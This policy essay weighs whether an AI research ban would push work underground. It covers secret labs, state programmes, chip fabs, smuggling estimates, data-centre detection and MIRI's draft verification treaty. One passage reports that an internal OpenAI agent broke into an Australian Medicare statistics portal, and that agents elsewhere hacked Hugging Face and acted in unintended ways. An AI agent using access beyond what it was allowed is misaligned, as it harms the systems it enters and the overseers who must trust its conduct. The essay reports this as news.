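Secret groups could also read whatever legal researchers published and build on it without sharing their own discoveries. A narrow ban would give fewer people a reason to hide, but it would leave more published work for those who do. AI might also do some of the work that a secret team can't safely hire people to do. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. Larger models need more chips, which a small group may not have.

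A ban could make secret projects rarer but give each one a better chance of being first. A small secret laboratory is now very unlikely to beat the leading companies. If those companies stopped, the laboratory would have far fewer competitors and much more time. How worrying this is depends on whether a small laboratory could succeed at all.

### Government programmes

Secrecy handicaps a government much less. It can fund research from taxes without selling anything, recruit scientists who are used to secret work, and imprison those who leak. Classified research already has its own networks of experts, so a state team wouldn't have to work alone. A government could also take over the staff and equipment of a company that used to work in the open.

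Members of an international agreement have reason to suspect one another. Each would be safest if all the others stopped their research, but a country that stops while a rival continues in secret could fall behind militarily. Scher and colleagues expect governments to negotiate with little mutual trust, so they make verification central to MIRI's draft agreement.

Fear of AI might discourage governments from cheating. A government that stopped its research because it expected superintelligence to kill everyone would endanger itself by building one in secret. But it might have joined the agreement for other reasons, such as holding back a rival, or its security services might think they could control a system that others couldn't. Whether fear prevents cheating depends largely on whether leaders believe in the danger, and signing an agreement doesn't prove that they do.

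Employees might also expose a programme. Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American scheme for reporting financial wrongdoing, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to people in secret state laboratories, which could extend to their families. A reward is of little use to someone who can't leave the country, so this approach would probably work better against companies than against authoritarian governments.

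Even a covert government project would probably have less compute than an open industry. In one version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million used for AI research and development worldwide at the start of 2029. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, each step of the covert work would have to be 200 times as dangerous as a step of open work to produce as much risk over a fixed period. If speed grew with the square root of compute, it would have to be about 14 times as dangerous. These estimates are only as reliable as the scenario's assumption about how many chips a government could hide.

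It is hard to say whether state research would be more dangerous than commercial research. A government has no customers to impress and could go slowly. But it might also want weapons, and secrecy laws would stop its scientists from warning the public about a problem. The underground objection is strongest for state programmes because of their resources, though it is much less clear that they would be as reckless as the terrorists Kurzweil had in mind.

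### How open is legal AI research?

*k* compares hidden research with legal research, so its value depends on how safe and open legal research is. Kurzweil contrasted underground research with a world where ethics and regulation restrain researchers. But outsiders often can't see what AI companies are doing even when they operate legally, as a breach of an Australian government website showed in 2026.

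On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from another government body. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it ran on an unreleased model. The agent viewed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and the portal held no personal records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

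OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began this review after OpenAI's agents hacked the American company Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and government staff found the message the next day. Information Age found from documents tabled in parliament that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

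The email came twelve weeks after the breach. OpenAI had known about the breach for about the last four of those weeks without telling the government, and there is no sign that it knew earlier. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and should have come forward much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the government might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways.

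Companies can have good reasons for not releasing a model. A reader of *Against an AI Research Moratorium* noted that OpenAI held back GPT-4 for several months and invited outside experts to assess its dangers. But the public can't tell whether a company is testing an unreleased model carefully or using it for secret research.

The second possibility could become more important as AI takes over AI research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that if automated research could produce an extremely powerful system within a few months, a company might want to do it in secret. The essay also lists reasons this might fail. Training a powerful model may require contact with many customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as more people know. An illegal project would also face the risk of leaks, and its staff would have to worry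 about prison as well.

Secrecy inside legal companies weakens the underground objection, because a ban would reduce openness less than its critics suppose. If legal and hidden research were equally dangerous, *k* would be 1 and any slowdown would reduce the risk over a fixed period. But the Medicare case suggests that a gap remains between them. OpenAI searched its own records, told the agency and sent an executive to apologise in public, whereas an illegal laboratory would have had strong reasons to stay silent. The Australian government also set up a task force to consider whether anyone had broken the law.

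Governments can also widen that gap. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would support. If such rules, or permanent outside inspectors, made legal research safer, hidden research would be more dangerous by comparison and *k* would rise. A ban might be worth its risks while companies disclose so little, but it could become harder to justify once legal research is safer.

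## Could advanced chips be made or obtained in secret?

A hidden AI project can advance only as fast as its chips allow. If a restriction stopped chips from improving, anyone who still wanted better ones would have to build a secret fab, buy them on a black market, or find a government that had refused to adopt the restriction.

### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia designed the chips that supplied more than half of the AI computing power sold in 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD designed much of the rest. These companies own no leading-edge fabs, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC earns about 70% of the world's foundry revenue and makes almost all the leading AI chips designed outside China. Only Samsung and Intel run manufacturing processes comparable to TSMC's.

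TSMC prints the finest layers of advanced chips with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix supplied more than half in 2025.

A regulator would therefore have few companies to watch, but those companies answer to different governments. Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) describes how US, Dutch and Chinese rules affect what a Californian chip designer can sell and what a Taiwanese foundry can build.

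Few companies can afford to start making advanced chips. As early as 2012, in a Financial Times article that Gwern quotes, Intel argued that a company needed about $9 billion a year in revenue to build new fabs.

A supplier with a large market share can still be easy to replace. In 1993 one Japanese plant made 60% of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips, or more than 90% by another account. When an accident closed the plant, memory prices shot up, but the industry identified plenty of substitutes within a week. ASML's position is much stronger because no other company sells extreme-ultraviolet machines.

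### Gwern's case against hidden fabs

Gwern doubts that anyone could hide a competitive fab, mainly because it would be so large. Intel's Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet of cleanroom, about the area of five football pitches. A fab can contain more than 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water and a three-mile internal railway for moving wafers. One fab drew 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Intel planned to build Fab 42 with 45,000 tons of steel, 10.5 million hours of labour and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads.

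Building a chip factory underground would be easier than keeping it secret. Norwegian builders, who have long experience with underground power stations, report that building underground costs only about 25% more than ordinary construction. But being underground wouldn't hide the factory's power and water supplies, its orders for specialised machines or its thousands of workers.

The owner of a secret fab also could not recover its cost by selling chips to the whole world, so only a state could pay for one. A 2003 American report that Gwern cites considered whether the Defense Department should build its own fab in case the industry moved to China. It concluded that even a government fab would keep up for only a generation or two of chips, because it would lose the benefit of commercial research.

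Things made in small quantities also tend to be worse. According to Gwern, the engineers who built an early computer at Princeton in the 1940s found that cheap, mass-produced vacuum tubes failed less often than expensive ones advertised for long life, because the manufacturers had learned so much from making them in bulk. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it, so a hidden fab with little practice would throw away a lot of its output.

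People who expect chipmaking to go underground often compare it to the illegal drug trade. Gwern points out that chemists worked out how to make heroin more than a century ago and that drug laboratories are generally small and simple, yet many still need lawless areas and a cartel's protection. One reader of the essay added that any farmer can grow opium, and that if making drugs took as much capital in one place as a modern fab does, the war on drugs would end fairly quickly.

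Counterfeit electronics are a closer comparison. Gwern notes that they come from legitimate factories, not hidden ones. The factories make them either with the approval of local officials or in extra shifts when the production line is supposed to be idle. A forbidden AI chip could likewise come from a legal fab.

Something like this seems to have happened already. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, names TSMC as one of two manufacturers of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. American rules severely restrict what Huawei can buy. In October 2024, TSMC told the American government that somebody might have broken those rules, and officials opened an investigation into TSMC's role. Inspectors who looked only for secret construction sites would have missed this, because the suspected violation was a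 well-known fab making chips for a restricted customer.

Gwern's argument is strongest against a fab that has to compete on price. A government that wanted chips for one secret project could accept a much smaller and more wasteful plant. Suppose its fab processed 500 wafers a month, 1% of the capacity of a 50,000-wafer plant. If each wafer held 60 chips the size of an H100, and half of them worked, the fab would make about 180,000 working chips a year. That is 1.4% of the AI computing power sold in 2025, but it would be plenty for a single project. Governments have also kept very large projects secret, including the Manhattan Project, which cost about as much as a leading-edge fab.

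The small plant would still need extreme-ultraviolet machines or a substitute for them, stacked memory, packaging equipment, and people who know how to use it all. A state would probably find it harder to get these than to hide the building.

### States that build in the open

Gwern discussed hidden fabs because critics often predict them. Some of his readers thought the real problem was that governments would never agree to a restriction. A country that stops improving its chips immediately hurts its own economy. Each country that joins makes staying out more profitable, because a holdout faces less competition and can use the better chips itself. One reader compared this to carbon emissions, where governments face similar incentives and have struggled to cooperate.

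On this view, the main chipmaking countries would refuse to sign, or China would go ahead with its own programme even if the others signed. The holdouts would not be a few rogue states building fabs in secret. The reader also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the countries that enforced the nuclear treaty kept their own bombs, whereas those enforcing a ban on better chips would have to give up a great deal.

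Gwern replied that a chip is small and easy to trade, so the country that makes it gets little of the benefit, whereas a country that builds a bomb keeps it. This argument is much weaker now than it may have been in 2012, because Nvidia earns very high margins and governments treat AI chips as a source of military power.

Gwern also replied by asking how many decades China would need to catch up if it could use no foreign supplier for any of the hundreds or thousands of specialised steps in chipmaking. His question was about whether China could continue, while the reader had been talking about whether it would want to. The United States has since cut China off from some of those suppliers, which partly answers his question.

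### American export controls since 2022

The table lists the main changes described in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on a list of companies that need special permission to buy American technology |
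| October 2022 | It restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and extends them to more chips |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
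| January 2026 | A formal rule sets the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |

The January rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and they faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

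Many of those chips never arrived. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing was holding them back because it didn't want to depend more heavily on American technology. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

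The November rule closes a large gap. Before it, Chinese companies could rent most advanced chips in foreign data centres, even when they could not import them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November.

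Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review, the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

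These controls are the closest thing to a real test of a chip restriction, but they target mainly one country while others keep buying the newest chips. Smugglers can therefore draw on a legal market that sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A worldwide halt in production would leave them only the existing stock, and under a worldwide freeze on chip design there would be no better chip to smuggle. In this respect, a worldwide restriction would probably be harder to evade than these controls.

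Other differences point the opposite way. China's rivals are keener to enforce rules that hurt China than they would be to enforce rules that hurt themselves. Because chip progress continued elsewhere, Chinese engineers could also copy approaches that had already worked.

The rules have also changed so often that the effect of any one of them is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, China legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. In 2026 China's own import limits kept out chips that the US had approved, so a shortage in China that year was partly the Chinese government's choice.

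### How many chips do smugglers move?

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. It expected smuggling to grow as AI became more important to the Chinese state. Its 2025 report gave a median estimate for 2024 of about 140,000 chips, and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS modeled the main smuggling channels, basing its inputs on known cases where it could, and ran the model many times with different values to see how widely the total varied. In the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, but the range runs from 1% to 40%. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS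 calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI made a later estimate by two methods. The first starts with court cases and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were diverted towards China. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

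The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median estimate of 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

The table compares these results with those of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, which extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. All figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

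| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. All of them rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. If outsiders detected 80%, the estimated total would be much lower.

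Prosecutors have started to bring large cases. In the biggest so far, they accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and imply that most of the rest did too. In Singapore, authorities charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee cites press reports that smugglers had begun moving Blackwell chips too. Many of these allegations have not yet been proven in court.

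The estimates show that a restriction is widely evaded when the goods are small, valuable and legal almost everywhere else. Epoch AI's median estimate equals about a third of all the AI computing power in China, but only about 3% of the world total. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise, which they could not do if China had joined the restriction and enforced it.

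Enforcement has also been weak. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably earned about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. A better-funded agency might catch many more shipments, so these figures are a poor guide to what a serious international effort could achieve.

Controls that leak can still make chips much more expensive. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. If price-performance had instead improved by its usual 49%, the same money would have bought about four and a half times as much compute as it did. For that buyer, compute became more expensive instead of cheaper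 as Moore's Law would predict, partly because of Beijing's import limits.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

Expensive chips give developers a reason to get more out of each one, and DeepSeek is the usual example. The company reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100, to comply with the 2022 rules, mainly by slowing data transfer between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the hardware.

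DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. They used a network that activates only about 37 billion of its 671 billion adjustable numbers for each piece of text. They also scheduled the work so chips could compute while data was moving between them, which helped make up for the H800's slow links.

That scheduling is the best evidence that the controls caused some of the gains. The other two methods save money even without a shortage, and American companies were working on similar ideas. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend in algorithmic progress. He supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down the idea that they had backfired, but the arithmetic is plausible. If algorithms improve 3-fold or 4-fold a year, a model that matches a rival's from the year before should need only a quarter to a third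 of the compute.

It is also unclear how scarce chips were for Chinese developers. American officials have claimed that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, used banned Blackwell chips for training, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A November 2026 study supports the claim, having found numerical patterns in published Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwells. These claims concern models later than V3, so they don't settle how DeepSeek achieved its first big savings.

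A freeze on chip progress would give every developer an incentive like DeepSeek's to use chips more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold to fully offset a freeze in price-performance. DeepSeek's experience doesn't show that a chip shortage can produce an increase that large, because nobody knows how fast the company would have progressed with plenty of chips.

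### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that they are about six months behind. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and Epoch AI has published two figures for how far downloadable models trail, three months and fifteen months.

If smuggled chips were a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world total. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold disadvantage is a lag of about ten months. The observed gap is close to that, as it should be if compute matters as much as we assumed in the earlier calculations. This is only a rough check, since national totals don't show how much compute went into any single model, and Chinese companies also rented chips abroad.

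The gap may grow. The Indian Express reports that Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relays an American report that the gap could widen through 2027. The report cites tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese analysts in the article expect tighter controls to speed up the switch to domestic chips.

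### Can China make its own?

So far, Chinese developers have preferred foreign chips. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, two used Chinese chips, according to CNAS. In late 2026 the H200, two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, still had capabilities no Chinese chip could match, CNA reports. Chinese officials wanted companies to keep their limited H200s for training and use domestic chips to run finished models.

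In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry, about five years after TSMC started producing such chips in volume. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China, so SMIC used older machines and exposed the wafer several times to draw a single fine layer. This takes longer, and each extra exposure can ruin the chip. The method gets harder with every generation, so SMIC needs better lithography to catch up.

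China is trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the country had apparently made a prototype, as CNAS also noted. Engineers had finished it in a high-security laboratory early that year, months before the public learned of it. The prototype could produce extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

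The prototype is the best evidence that someone could develop leading-edge chipmaking in secret. But a prototype fits in one building, and a chip industry needs many reliable machines and all the other equipment that goes with them. ASML took more than a decade to go from its first test machines to volume production. China may be quicker, because its engineers know the method works and it can hire experienced people.

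On Gwern's question about decades, the record so far suggests that losing foreign suppliers slows a determined state by years but does not stop it. Gwern cited a forecast that Chinese processors would match Intel's by about 2031. China's working chips made with extreme-ultraviolet lithography are due in 2028 at the earliest, with volume production later, so China will probably need until at least the early 2030s to reach TSMC's 2025 level.

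If the rest of the world froze its chip designs now and China refused to join, China would spend years catching up with the frozen designs before it could surpass them. The freeze would therefore work for a while even without China, as long as China could not draw on its foreign suppliers. A halt in production would be more fragile, because China could immediately start adding to its stock by making large numbers of older chips while participating countries made none.

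## Could dangerous AI be trained in secret on chips that already exist?

A secret AI project might not need new chips, because manufacturers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that two early writers, the legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller, thought AGI would be much harder to detect than nuclear weapons because it would need far less infrastructure. Miller therefore thought most countries would break a treaty against AGI.

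Sotala and Yampolskiy weren't so sure, because advanced research usually takes large investments, which governments might notice even with fairly modest surveillance. Since their survey was published in 2015, developers have begun filling whole data centres with chips to train a single model, so their caveat has held up better than the view they were reporting.

### How visible is a large training run?

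A training run of 10^27 FLOP is about 300 times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. An H100 running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need nearly four months to finish the run. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $560 million for the whole run. The chips would draw around 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

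The biggest sites are much larger than that. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had cost $18 billion to build and drew about 691 megawatts when TechSpot reported on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power use of such sites to that of small cities, and says the largest go from empty land to working data centre in under two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that if training runs keep growing at their recent pace, the largest run in two years' time could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100 chips.

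Epoch AI finds these sites without help from intelligence agencies, using satellite images, building permits and records of gas turbines. It estimates a site's computing power partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A government could probably find much more, since it has other sources and Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. But most of the companies in the database aren't trying to hide.

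Epoch AI told 404 Media that smaller data centres, below 100 megawatts, are less likely to be reported, and that together they could hold a lot of compute. A 100-megawatt site could power about 77,000 H100s, enough to finish the 10^27 FLOP run in five months. Epoch AI also warned that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it, because developers rent chips from cloud companies, sometimes under secret deals. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as only one of several ways to check a future AI agreement.

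### Does cheaper computing make secrecy easier?

Although the largest training runs are getting easier to detect, better algorithms and cheaper compute are making any given capability easier to develop in secret. A capability that only a few companies can afford today becomes affordable for smaller companies, then for university laboratories, and eventually perhaps for people working at home.

In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. They use this to argue against research on more efficient algorithms, which they consider just as dangerous as better hardware. The same reasoning supports slowing chip progress, because a freeze would keep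 powerful hardware expensive.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the same capability will take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in five years (10^27 / 3^5), even if chips never improve. If price-performance also grows 1.4-fold a year, each FLOP will then cost less than a fifth of what it costs now.

The table shows what a four-month training run would need. In the last column, the work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports.

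| | Today | In five years, if chips stop improving | In five years, if chips keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 410 | 410 |
| Price of the chips | $3.1 billion | $13 million | $2.4 million |
| Power | 130 megawatts | 0.5 megawatts | 0.05 megawatts |

Better algorithms account for most of the change. A freeze on chip progress would keep the price at $13 million instead of $2.4 million, but many companies could afford either. Better algorithms alone would bring it down to $2.4 million about a year and a half later. Nobody would notice a power draw of half a megawatt, so in this example the freeze does little to keep the project visible.

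Chip efficiency matters more for a capability that is harder to reach. If a capability takes 10^29 FLOP to reach today, a four-month run in five years would still need about 41,000 H100-equivalents. They would draw 54 megawatts with today's chips, but only 5 with improved ones. The world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. Inspectors could check all of these, but the 5-megawatt project would be too small to be among them.

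This depends on how fast algorithms improve. A capability that initially takes 10^27 FLOP to train would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP five years later if efficiency doubled every year, but only about 10^23 if it grew 6-fold a year. A secret group might need even less if it copied what others had already done. MIRI's lowest estimate of this catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, which would reduce 10^27 FLOP to 10^24 in two and a half years.

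But small groups may gain less from better algorithms than large groups do, if future gains depend on scale as much as those that Gundlach and colleagues studied. This wouldn't make much difference at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than DeepSeek-V3 used. It could slow the later stages, when somebody with a few chips could otherwise achieve the capability.

The leading companies would also benefit from cheaper compute. If open research continued, they would probably reach a dangerous capability years before anyone could train it in a small hidden data centre, so the first dangerous system would come from a developer that regulators could see. The main risk from hidden groups would then be that they could build further copies with fewer precautions. If open research were banned, a hidden group could be first, so keeping compute expensive would be more valuable.

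### How likely is a hidden data centre to be found?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are less confident about smaller ones. The table shows their judgement for each cluster size and how long it would take before a cluster of that size could reach the 10^27 FLOP capability, if a training run lasts four months and algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

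| H100-equivalents in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Years until the capability fits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 0 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.2 |
| Below 100 | Possibly quite difficult | More than 6.3 |

These judgements are mostly about data centres that nobody is deliberately hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that inspectors could not completely rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one would be difficult. How small a hidden site they could find depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

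*How to Catch a GPU* also uses chip counts to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million chips produced, it can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It expects that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in twelve days. But somebody would have to gather all the missing chips in one place, where they would draw nearly twice as much power as Prometheus. Counting chips therefore works best when combined with methods that look for large buildings and unusual power use.

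Adding more checks doesn't necessarily make cheating much riskier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting one kind of violation and a 40% chance of detecting another, their chance of catching a careful cheater would be about 40%. This is a simplification, because the easiest violation to hide may also be the least useful.

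Longer secret projects are also more likely to be found. If authorities had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site in any given year (a made-up figure for illustration), a one-year project would escape detection 70% of the time, but a five-year project only 17% of the time. Slower chip progress could therefore also help by giving a whistleblower or a foreign agency more time to expose a hidden group, since a group that can't upgrade its hardware needs longer to finish.

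### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement that relies on large training runs being visible. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which the MIRI team thinks could take decades.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It doesn't try to stop people from using these models, because anyone can already download many of them.

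The upper limit is strict by present standards, since DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute. The authors chose it partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

A second rule makes these limits enforceable. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the coalition and open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find the clusters in their countries and bring them under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely.

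Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. People with a permitted cluster could therefore secretly exceed the lower limit, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical. Few private individuals own that much hardware. The authors admit that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce because small clusters are difficult to find, and say it might have to be lowered to eight.

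Members could also demand to inspect a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection unanimously, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries' intelligence services would still watch each other, and a refusal would look suspicious.

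### Why the thresholds would not last

If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, the compute needed to train a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall to the 10^24 limit in a little over six years. In about ten and a half years it would fall to 10^22, and anyone could train it without telling the coalition. Keeping the first year's level of protection would mean lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to one over two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

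Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt might give inspectors little warning.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods, as well as on methods that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort by at least 90%, which allows a rough estimate of the delay. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to one H100-equivalent after 25 years. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, it would have to fall that far after only about eight years. So a ban that cut effort by 90% might not keep the thresholds useful for the decades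 intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about enforcement. They accept that some people might share results through an underground network, but they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. They give no source for the 99.9% figure, and their point that illegal researchers would lose nearly all their funding is easier to defend.

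### Would the draft slow chip progress?

Most of the draft's hardware rules concern who has chips and what they do with them. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

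The Executive Council may also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap would let countries replace old chips and expand modestly, but would stop them from building up a stock they could use to race ahead if they left the agreement. The article on research also restricts work on improving how AI-relevant chips are made and on designing faster or more efficient ones.

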